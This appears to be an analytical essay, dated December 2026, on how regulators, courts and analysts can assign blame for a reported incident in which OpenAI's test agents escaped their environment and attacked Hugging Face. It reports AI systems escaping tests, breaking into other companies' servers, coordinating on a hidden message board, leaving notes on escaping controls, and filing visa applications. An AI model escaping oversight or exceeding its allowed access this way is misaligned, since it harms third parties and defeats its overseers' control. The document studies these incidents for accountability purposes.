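California attributes the attack to an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety. That claim needs evidence of earlier conduct, and some exists. Staff saw signs of trouble three times, and each time the tests continued or soon restarted. Executives reportedly responded to a warning about monitoring with a deadline. Independent security researchers told the New York Times that OpenAI initially ignored their reports of flaws in its systems. These episodes fit Vaughan's concept of the normalization of deviance.

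Other evidence fits less well. OpenAI reported the flaw it found in July to the software's maker within a day, announced its models' role in the attack within about a day of discovering it, and invited outside researchers in while its own investigation was still running. Korbak and colleagues, the three people it had just fired, write that until that week staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. They wanted the company to return to that openness, so they had a reason to describe it warmly, but they had little reason to protect OpenAI's managers. A company can let staff speak freely and still overrule them whenever a release is due, and the leaked e-mails are closer to that pattern.

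Some commentators skipped this step. On the day the e-mails became public, Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, blamed a "greedy company", called for new management, and predicted that the story would be the first exhibit in lawsuits, comparing it to the Ford Pinto scandal. The comparison also fits in a way Marcus did not intend, because readers misread the Pinto memo and could likewise misread the OpenAI e-mails until someone establishes which tests they concerned.

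### Pressure from rivals

Joshua Saxe, a security executive quoted by 杨, thought OpenAI's security was about what one would expect from a laboratory that had grown so fast and cared more about beating competitors than protecting its own infrastructure. The executives' reply to the e-mails supports this view, since release dates matter largely because competitors have them too. Other leading developers have also had similar incidents, which would be unlikely if the causes lay entirely within OpenAI.

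Competition explains less about the prototype, which had no release date. After the incident, OpenAI stopped training that model and slowed some of its other work. It could evidently delay work once it saw a strong enough reason, which weakens any claim that it had no choice in July because of competition. OpenAI's complaint that it has been singled out may be justified, but unequal enforcement is a reason to criticize the enforcers and does not change what the company owed Hugging Face.

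### Why Anthropic's record can't be ranked against OpenAI's

According to 杨, Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their AI systems escaped from test environments and attacked other computers without the companies' knowledge. IAPS describes a milder case at Anthropic, in which a simulated user told its model Claude to break out of a test environment, and Claude did so but did not attack anyone else. Given Anthropic's disclosures, that case should not be taken to represent all of its incidents.

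Yang's summary also reports that OpenAI had the largest number of worrying incidents and, in experts' view, some of the most serious. This may be right, but the two companies' totals come from very different searches. After July, OpenAI reviewed millions of its models' test and training runs, and California's figure of over 80 emerged during an investigation with subpoenas. OpenAI's higher total may therefore partly reflect closer scrutiny. Each company also decides for itself what counts as losing control. A fair ranking would need the same definition, a similar search, and the number of tests each company ran. Until then, outsiders can compare single events, and can safely say that the attack on Hugging Face was far worse than the one escape IAPS describes.

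## How regulators and courts assign responsibility on incomplete evidence

Nobody outside OpenAI can say who let its tests resume on 7 July 2026, and an analyst can only ask. A regulator or court can order the company to answer, or can apply a legal rule that doesn't depend on the answer. Compelling an answer takes longer but may reveal who did what, whereas under such a rule the company often pays and the individuals remain unidentified.

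### Forcing the evidence out

A subpoena orders someone to hand over documents or testify. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States, uses a version called a civil investigative demand, which can also require written answers. The FTC doesn't need evidence of wrongdoing to send one. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the inquiry only has to fall within the agency's authority, and the demand has to be reasonably specific and relevant.

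The FTC sent such demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that each is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. Investigators can use the responses to compare what a company told its customers with what its staff told one another. Curi's source said the FTC also planned to send demands to other AI organizations and to compel top executives to testify. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, had already named METR, which has reviewed both companies. A promise of confidentiality doesn't normally excuse anyone from such a demand, so the FTC might obtain reviewers' notes on material that a developer redacted.

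A company has up to 20 days to ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal judge to enforce the demand, and the company can appeal. Less visibly, its lawyers can haggle over search terms and deliver documents in batches, starting with the harmless ones.

California opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Within seven weeks the state had sued, complaining of thin and redacted answers. The lawsuit lets the state demand documents under the supervision of a judge, who can penalize a party for withholding evidence.

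A company that withholds documents as privileged normally has to list them in a privilege log, which gives each document's date, author, recipients and general subject. In the case of the 400 orders, an entry might show that the engineer wrote to the executive and a company lawyer about the backup address two weeks before the test. Investigators couldn't read the message, but they would know the executive had received it. Companies can make the log less useful by describing documents vaguely, or by delivering it months late with thousands of entries for opponents to challenge.

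When the two sides disagree about an entry, a judge can read the document in private, as Magistrate Judge Wang did with a sample of OpenAI's messages about the deleted books. This gives a reliable answer about each document, but it takes time. In the lawsuits over the painkiller Vioxx, the manufacturer, Merck, claimed privilege over about 30,000 documents. The judge read them himself, but after Merck went to an appeals court, a law professor had to re-review a sample of about 2,000.

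Bank examiners routinely read banks' internal files without waiting for a dispute, and must keep them confidential. Since 2006, a U.S. federal statute has let banks show examiners privileged documents without waiving privilege against anyone else. AI developers have no general protection of this kind. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers and test their models, and its staff and experts must keep the information confidential.

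Confidential inspection findings help the inspector much more than the public. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, but the public learned this only from a review published afterwards. Until then, outsiders could not tell whether the supervisors had missed the problems or had found them and failed to make the bank fix them.

None of these tools can recover a record that nobody kept. American securities rules therefore require brokers to preserve business messages. In December 2021 JPMorgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay the SEC $125 million and admitted that staff had done business over WhatsApp and personal texts that the firm had not saved. The SEC did not have to prove what the messages contained. SB 53 requires developers to keep the text they redact, but that requirement doesn't cover staff chats or test logs.

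Destroying or falsifying records to impede a federal investigation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Hiding an incident can be a crime even for someone who did not cause it, as in the case of Joseph Sullivan, Uber's security chief. In November 2016, ten days after testifying to the FTC about Uber's security, Sullivan learned that hackers had taken data on some 57 million riders and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000, and they signed NDAs that falsely stated they had taken no data. A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the FTC and concealing a crime, and he received three years' probation. But openly withholding documents on a lawyer's advice is not normally a crime, and California's case against OpenAI is civil.

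### Rules that need fewer facts

A court can sometimes hold a company liable without seeing its confidential files.

| Rule | What the accuser still has to prove | Hidden fact that no longer matters |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | That the product or activity caused the harm | How careful the company was |
| Burden-shifting | An injury that suggests carelessness by someone in a known group | Which of them did what |
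| Collective knowledge | That employees knew all the relevant facts between them | Whether any one person knew them all |
| Public nuisance | An unreasonable interference with a right the public shares | Which act harmed which victim |
| Unfair competition | A practice that is unlawful, unfair or likely to mislead | Whether anyone meant to deceive |

Strict liability means that whoever causes harm must pay for it, however careful they were. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued for this rule in *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling* (1944), after a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. One of his reasons was that an injured person can hardly know the manufacturing process as well as the manufacturer does. California adopted the rule for defective products in 1963. Courts also apply it to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, but it remains unclear whether testing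 a hacking model without safeguards would count. If it did, Hugging Face could rely on its own records and OpenAI's published admissions.

Burden-shifting rules require the people who hold the evidence to explain themselves. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from appendix surgery with an injured shoulder and couldn't say who had hurt him. The California Supreme Court held that everyone who had charge of him while he was unconscious could be called on to explain what had happened. The trial judge later found against them, even though they testified that they had seen nothing go wrong.

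The European Union's new product liability directive, which covers software, takes a similar approach. For products sold after 9 December 2026, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court will presume the product defective, though the manufacturer can rebut that presumption. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so it would not have helped a company like Hugging Face.

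Under the collective-knowledge doctrine, courts treat a company as knowing everything its employees collectively know. A Bank of New England customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank did not file the reports the law required. The judge told jurors that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second another part and a third the rest, the bank knew all of it. An appeals court approved this instruction in 1987, though it also relied on evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duty.

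This doctrine could matter when information is not shared within a company. Since OpenAI's responders knew about the agents' message board on 27 June, a court that applied the doctrine could treat the company as having known about it when testing resumed, even if its leaders did not know. But in 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to combine employees' knowledge to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims to the government.

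California's suit against OpenAI uses the last two rules in the table. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state calls the company a public nuisance. The state wants a judge to order changes to how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the practices the state considers risky. Nuisance law fits this purpose because the court's main task is to remove a continuing danger, and it can do that without knowing who approved a particular test.

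Some public nuisance claims still require proof of what a company knew. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes. The local governments suing them had to prove that the companies had known the paint was dangerous, but not whose paint was in which house. Some courts also think the doctrine has been stretched too far. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers because it would not extend nuisance law to the sale of a legal product.

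Under California's unfair-competition law, the state only has to show that a statement was likely to mislead the public, not that anyone relied on it or that executives knew it was false. A court could therefore compare OpenAI's published assurances about its testing directly with what happened. SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those a developer made reasonably and in good faith, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025). A dispute about good faith would make the sealed e-mails relevant again.

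### Do these rules punish the careful?

One objection to a rule that ignores how careful a company was is that a developer must pay for an accident even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts that attribute the combined knowledge of employees to their company can find the company guilty even when no individual employee is.

The usual reply is that careful companies pay damages less often. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 2%. A developer that must pay for every accident it causes would save $3 million in expected damages, so it has a reason to take the precaution even if no court could check whether it did. It can also be fair to make a developer that earns money from risky tests pay for the accidents they cause, as a blasting company does, without accusing its managers of recklessness.

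This is a good reply about compensation but a weaker one about punishment, because the public takes a conviction to mean that someone behaved badly. It also assumes that victims can find out who harmed them. If they can't, strict liability gives a company a reason to hide accidents that it might have disclosed if proof of care were a defense.

Individuals need more protection than companies. A company decides how its staff pass on warnings, so it is fair to hold it responsible for a warning that never arrived. In the *Ybarra* case, a nurse who had seen nothing could do little to avoid liability. Applying the same rule to everyone on an AI developer's testing team would hurt the engineer in the case of the 400 orders, who may not have the documents needed for a defence.

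### Empty minutes: the Delaware cases

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. The duty of oversight comes from *In re Caremark* (1996), which settled before trial. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million after federal investigations into payments to doctors who referred patients to it. In approving the settlement, Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a system for reporting problems to them. They are liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, and he thought such claims were among the hardest in company law to win.

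The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the Caremark test in 2006 and divided it into two parts. Directors act in bad faith if they make no attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore the information it produces, but not if they are merely incompetent.

Shareholders rarely know what directors discussed, but Delaware law lets them inspect some company records before suing. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell Creameries had inspected its records after a listeria outbreak linked to its products killed three people and forced it to recall everything it sold. The records mentioned no board committee on food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received worrying inspection results for years, but the board minutes recorded no regular discussion of food safety.

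A lower court dismissed the claim, partly because Blue Bell had safety manuals and government inspections. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed. Leo Strine, the chief justice, reasoned that these arrangements operated below the board and did not show that the directors themselves had tried to oversee food safety. Blue Bell sold only ice cream, so food safety was "mission critical". If such a company's board minutes never mentioned regular safety discussions, it was fair to infer that none took place.

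The Boeing decision of 2021 followed two crashes of the 737 MAX that killed 346 people. Boeing's shareholders had obtained more than 44,000 documents. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn found no sign in them that the board had a committee responsible for aircraft safety, discussed safety regularly, or required managers to bring safety problems to it. The directors had received reports about production schedules and costs. They held their first call about the first crash more than three weeks after it, and attendance was optional. Zurn let the claim proceed on both parts of the test, since the shareholders had also alleged that the directors treated that crash as a publicity problem instead of a warning.

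In both cases, the judges were deciding whether to dismiss the claims before trial, not whether the directors had neglected safety. At that stage, a Delaware judge assumes that the specific facts in the complaint are true and gives shareholders the benefit of every reasonable inference, even one that is no more likely than the alternative. The directors had not yet testified, and they might have said that they discussed safety over dinner or in sessions where nobody took notes. The Blue Bell case settled for $60 million in 2020 and the Boeing case for $237.5 million in 2021, so no court decided whether such discussions had taken place.

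An analyst can therefore write that the records supported a claim of bad faith strongly enough for the case to continue, but not that a court found bad faith. Minutes also become weaker evidence as boards learn from these cases. A company can put "safety" on every agenda, and its minutes will show that the topic came up but not whether anyone asked a hard question. Since Delaware narrowed their inspection rights in 2025, shareholders can usually obtain formal board materials, but seldom e-mails of the kind that helped Boeing's shareholders.

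OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which would make it harder to claim that the board had no reporting system. Shareholders would have to argue that the committee existed only on paper, or that it learned of the alarms in June and July and consciously did nothing. Any damages would go to OpenAI rather than to Hugging Face.

### What developers have to report

Incident-reporting laws are meant to get some evidence to the government before anyone has to sue for it. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds detail to a more general duty in the AI Act.

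| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to report | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, and some deception of the developer by a model | Largely the same | Death, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, major disruption of infrastructure, and serious cybersecurity breaches |
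| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| How fast | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What the public sees | Anonymous yearly totals | Mostly summaries | No individual reports as a rule |

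California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, and the state's first yearly summary of them is not due until January 2027. The largest developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and these summaries are also confidential. A developer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

The first big test of SB 53 showed how little it covers. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state thought the attack on Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold because nobody had died or been injured. SB 53 does cover a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The May and June sightings of the message board would have been even harder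 to bring under the law. OpenAI opposed SB 53 but has since asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The developer also decides, at least at first, whether an event meets the definition. ARI, an advocacy group, objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and would have to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more favourable. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, but agrees that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A lower threshold would help, but officials would have more reports to sort through.

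The European code would have come closer to covering the July attack. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. They must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. But the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the code may not cover tests like OpenAI's.

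A confidential report can still help later investigators because it puts the company on record about when it discovered the problem. If an e-mail shows that managers knew two weeks earlier, investigators can prove that the company reported late without establishing who was to blame for the accident.

The American government has announced a broader duty to disclose incidents. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force, responded that all AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, point out that the task force did not explain how it would enforce the demand or what penalties would apply. Its statement cited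 no statute, only a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers. Until Congress or an agency with the right powers acts, a company that ignored the demand would risk political trouble more than a fine.

### Where the inquiries and bills stand

By early December 2026, the official inquiries into the summer's incidents had produced demands for evidence and one state lawsuit, but no trial findings. The FTC's civil investigative demands may precede litigation but do not accuse the companies of anything. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI said it would "engage constructively". Alabama had subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, is at its earliest stage. A group of state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October for allegedly misleading users, including children, about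 its chatbot's safety, but that case shouldn't be counted as another inquiry into the Hugging Face incident.

The European Commission at first relied on documents that OpenAI and Anthropic provided voluntarily. Its AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that such requests cover security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The Commission told Bloomberg in early December that it was still assessing the two companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Commission may argue that the companies failed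 to assess the risks of their internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the EU's AI Act extends to such research.

Members of Congress can ask questions too, but individual members can't compel answers. Twenty House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions on 29 October and asked for answers by 13 November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports their complaint that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter had not mentioned the employees who warned executives about monitoring. A company that replies voluntarily can leave out almost anything, as long as what it says is not false or misleading. A committee with subpoena power could have demanded the e-mails themselves.

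No federal law yet gives regulators a general power to inspect frontier AI developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would most change what investigators can learn, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions, so a victim like Hugging Face might recover its losses without proving which manager made the mistake.

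## How to state an attribution that can be revised

The records that regulators want from OpenAI may not become public for years, if ever. Until then, people who write about the company need to publish judgments that readers can use now and correct later. Intelligence analysts and cyberattack investigators have long experience with this, because they often have to say who did something without revealing how they know.

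### Likelihood and confidence

According to National Intelligence University, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons led Congress to require checks on how American intelligence reports express uncertainty. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets the rules in Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), which gives each term for likelihood a fixed range of probabilities.

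| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Likelihood concerns the event, while confidence concerns the evidence behind the estimate. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can say with high confidence that heads has an even chance. Someone who knows nothing about two boxers may also give each an even chance, but seeing their records could completely change that estimate. ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

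Analysts must separate information from assumptions, say what would change their minds, and explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones. They must not avoid a difficult judgment just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

National Intelligence University found that the directive never defined its confidence levels, so agencies use them inconsistently. Confidence can be defined by how much the estimate might change if the missing records appeared. It is high if hardly any plausible document would change the estimate much, and low if a single e-mail could reverse it.

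### Comparing rival explanations

ICD 203 tells analysts to consider alternative explanations. The best-known method for this is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists every plausible explanation and checks each piece of evidence against all of them in a grid. Evidence that fits every explanation doesn't help choose between them. The analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, but also reports the rivals and names future events that would change the ranking.

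In the case of the 400 orders, the executive may have ignored the warning, never read it, or asked for a repair that the board refused. The company's refusal to comment fits all three explanations. A message in which the executive asked the board to pay for the repair would be strong evidence against the first two.

Experiments don't support the claim in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, an account of the method's eight steps, that the method is "surprisingly effective" and "proven". Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. Those trained in it didn't follow all its steps, and the experiment gave only mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting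 intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, reported on the same experiment and found that analysts who used the method were slightly less accurate than those who did not. The two papers therefore count as one failure, but Martha Whitesmith's separate 2019 study also found that the method did not reduce confirmation bias.

The grid probably did poorly in part because it has no place for how probable each explanation was to begin with, which Bayes' rule requires. Mandel and colleagues cut the average error by 61% by adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaging them across analysts. People who write about AI companies could therefore use the grid to record which explanations they considered, and ask several colleagues to estimate the probabilities separately.

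### How, what, who and why

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) treats attribution as a matter of degree and divides the work into three levels. Technical investigators ask how the attackers got in, which they can often answer from logs and code. Operational analysts ask what kind of attack it was and what sort of group could have carried it out. Officials at the strategic level ask who was responsible and why, and have to rely much more on assumptions about motives. Uncertainty usually grows from one level to the next, and more technical detail doesn't necessarily reduce it at the strategic level.

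The evidence about the Hugging Face incident is similarly uneven. Sabin reports, based on OpenAI's account, that agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. Nobody has published the name of the person who let the tests resume. A reader impressed by the precise server count may put too much trust in a guess about who that person was.

In a cyberattack, investigators usually want to identify an organization, and an individual matters mainly as a link to it. A researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike, for instance, traced the online name "cpyy" to a person whose photo album showed a Chinese military building in Shanghai. When a safety failure occurs at an AI developer, everyone knows the organization from the start, and the hard part is identifying the individuals involved.

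Rid and Buchanan also compare two ways of making an attribution public. In October 2012 the American defence secretary, Leon Panetta, described an attack on the Saudi oil company Aramco and, a few paragraphs later, mentioned Iran's efforts in cyberspace. The press widely took this as an accusation, although Panetta had offered no evidence of a link. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five named Chinese officers and specified the victims and the stolen data, though it disclosed little of its forensic evidence. The second approach is fairer to the accused because they know what to deny. Rid and Buchanan add that publishing details lets outsiders improve the attribution.

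### Six steps, and one claim

An analyst of AI companies could combine these practices in six steps:

1. Name the sense of responsibility, and split the claim into parts that could be true or false separately.
2. List the evidence for each part by type, and count sources once if they depend on one another.
3. Write down the circumstances that could excuse the conduct before judging anyone's character.
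4. State what is missing and who holds it.
5. Give a likelihood and, separately, a confidence level.
6. Name the document that would change the verdict.

The claim that OpenAI's leaders were warned before July 2026 and went ahead is about culpability, because it depends on what people knew and what they did next. But "leaders" could mean the unnamed top executives who received two employees' e-mails about poor monitoring, or the managers who handled incidents. OpenAI says those managers did not know in early July about the agents' message board. Both accounts can be true, because they concern different warnings and may concern different people.

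Business Standard, 杨, Marcus and 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026) all rely on one New York Times story for their reports of the warning. Its reporters had seen the employees' messages, but it is less clear whether they read the executives' reply or heard about it from the employees. OpenAI's technical report is a separate source, but it shows only that staff saw signs of trouble in May and June, not that executives heard of them.

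The executives might be excused if they asked someone to check the monitoring and heard that it was adequate. They may also have thought that delaying the tests was risky, since OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. That excuse is weak if they could have postponed the release as well. They might also be excused if nobody could have foreseen such an attack. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, replies that benchmarks and expert assessments had already led people to expect that leading models could carry one out. But knowing that a model can hack a company is different from knowing that it will leave its test to do so, and Barry was writing after the event.

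OpenAI holds the full e-mails, the record of who approved the resumption on 7 July, and its unfinished review of how it responds to such incidents. California may obtain some of these through its lawsuit or through the subpoena described in CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

| Part of the claim | Public evidence | Likelihood | What could change it |
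|---|---|---|---|
| Employees warned top executives about monitoring | E-mails seen by reporters | Very likely | The full e-mails |
| Executives replied that tests had to go ahead quickly | The same news story | Very likely | The reply |
| OpenAI added no safeguards in response | Unnamed employees | Likely | Records of changes to its monitoring |
| The warning covered ExploitGym | A brief description of the e-mails | Roughly even chance | The full e-mails |
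| Whoever let the tests resume had seen the warning | None | No useful estimate | The approval of 7 July |

### Three ways to write it

An overstated version might read:

> OpenAI's leaders knew their AI was about to escape, ignored the staff who tried to stop it, and let it attack Hugging Face to protect a launch date.

The reported e-mails were about poor monitoring, not an imminent escape. The executives answered them, and the prototype that did most of the damage had no launch date to meet. Marcus's subtitle, "They raced ahead, anyway", is a milder real example. It is fair if it refers to OpenAI's testing in general, but many readers will think it refers to the test that led to the attack.

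An evasive version might read:

> Concerns were raised before the incident, and lessons have been learned.

This doesn't identify who raised the concerns, who heard them or what anyone did about them. It would be equally true if the executives had fixed everything the same day, so no document could prove it wrong. The AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, has a more defensible version of this problem. Its entry on the attack labels all the AI systems involved "alleged", including GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI has admitted that model's part in it. The label guards against unfair accusations, but readers can't tell which facts are still in dispute.

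A graded version might read:

> Two OpenAI employees very likely warned top executives, months before the attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives very likely replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so that the models could come out on time. There is a roughly even chance that the warning covered ExploitGym. No public record shows who let the tests resume on 7 July or whether that person had seen the warning. If they had, knew that it applied to ExploitGym and could have waited, they deserve blame for resuming without better monitoring. Confidence in the first two statements is moderate, because they rest on one newspaper's story. Confidence in the third is low. OpenAI holds the e-mails and the approval, which could change this verdict. (5 December 2026)

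The graded version is longer, and a newspaper would have to cut it, but it should keep the first sentence and the one about 7 July. Without the 7 July sentence, readers will assume that the executives who got the warning also approved the resumption.

### Do hedges protect powerful companies?

When a verdict is stated as a degree of confidence, a company that controls the missing documents can keep it unresolved indefinitely by withholding them. Its press office can also quote "roughly even chance" and leave out the rest of the verdict. Tobacco companies showed how long an industry can profit from doubt. Critics can fairly ask why OpenAI should benefit from uncertainty that it could end by releasing a few e-mails.

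This is a strong objection to the evasive version, but the graded one still includes serious criticism of OpenAI, namely that executives very likely received a warning and put speed first. It also identifies the records that the company has not released. Some findings need no hedge. OpenAI has admitted that its models broke into another company's systems, and it was responsible for running its tests safely. Overstatement can help a company more than caution does, because the company can disprove one detail and use that error to discredit everything else. If the e-mails turned out to concern another test, OpenAI could embarrass anyone who had written that its leaders knew an escape was coming, whereas the graded version would need only a small correction.

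The critics are right that careful wording can't force the records open. If the records stay closed, an executive who read the warning, understood it and ignored it may never be blamed. Only subpoenas, or legal rules that make the company explain itself, can deal with that.

### Do numbers give false precision?

Rid and Buchanan warn against "faux-precision", because a formula can hide a lack of insight. Suppose an analyst assigns a 90% probability that the warning existed, 50% that it covered ExploitGym, and 50% that the person who let the tests resume had seen it. Multiplying these gives about 23%, but that doesn't show that the person probably had no such warning, since both 50% figures reflect only outsiders' lack of knowledge. If the second probability could be anywhere from 30% to 70% and the third anywhere from 20% to 80%, the result is between about 5% and 50%. The analyst should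 publish that range or give no estimate.

Words without numbers can be even more misleading. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the work, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Stating a range such as 80–95% would have exposed the disagreement without implying that the analysts could distinguish 87% from 88%.

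Analysts seldom find out whether their attributions were right. Weather forecasters can check their percentages against the rain every day. Analysts could do something similar by predicting what particular documents will show, such as whether the e-mails mention ExploitGym, and tracking how often they are right as documents come out.

### What historians need now

A judgment can be revised only if the evidence survives. In early August, 15 Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve records (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*; Stan, 2026). *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) adds that the demand covered notes an agent had left itself on escaping its controls. But a duty to preserve evidence for a legal dispute usually ends with the dispute. Historians need companies to keep records for decades, including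 dull ones such as launch schedules, procedure manuals and records of alarms that came to nothing. OpenAI has preserved some unusual evidence. It kept the stored data of the service that agents took over in late June, and moved saved copies of the prototype into restricted storage. If those copies survive, future investigators may be able to run the same model again.

A developer could also deposit sealed copies of its records with a university or national archive, to be opened on a fixed date. The US Federal Reserve publishes full transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years, so economists can now check what its officials knew before the 2008 financial crisis. Studies of these meetings suggest that officials became less willing to disagree aloud after they learned in 1993 that the transcripts would be published, even with a delay. An AI developer would also need to use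 an archive it doesn't control and list any records it left out.

Documents may omit what people were afraid to write down, so historians should interview witnesses soon, before later news changes what they remember. The three safety researchers OpenAI fired are obvious candidates. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their allegation that the company used pretexts to punish them, which OpenAI denies. An embargo would let witnesses speak without having their words published right away. But telling an interviewer a secret can itself breach an NDA, so many witnesses would need the company's permission.

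An embargo may also fail in court, as Boston College learned from its Belfast Project. Between 2001 and 2006, the project's interviewers recorded interviews with former members of the IRA and of loyalist paramilitary groups about the conflict in Northern Ireland, and promised to keep each recording secret until the speaker died. The project director's contract limited this confidentiality to what American law allowed, but the agreements that interviewees signed did not mention that limit.

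In 2011 the American government, acting on a British request, subpoenaed interviews that had been given under a promise of secrecy and might bear on the murder of Jean McConville, a mother of ten whom the IRA had abducted in 1972. A federal appeals court ruled in 2012 that the promise did not defeat the subpoenas. It later cut the number of interviews to be handed over from 85 to 11, and the Northern Irish police received them in 2013. Prosecutors used recordings against Ivor Bell, a former IRA leader, but in 2019 a Belfast judge excluded them as unreliable, partly because a speaker who expected secrecy for life was free to lie.

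An archive of interviews about AI companies should tell witnesses in writing that a court might order it to release their interviews, and let them consult their own lawyers before the interview. Interviewers could leave questions about possible crimes until any related lawsuits end. Some witnesses would still say less than they know. Congress could protect such interviews from subpoenas, as it already protects identifiable data in some health research, but people harmed by an accident might then lose evidence they need.

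Analysts should date each version of a published judgment, keep the old versions available, and explain what new evidence led to each change. If California obtains the OpenAI e-mails and they mention ExploitGym, the analyst should raise the probability that the warning covered that test from roughly even to almost certain. The analyst should announce the change at the top of the page, because people who read the first version are unlikely to go looking for a correction.
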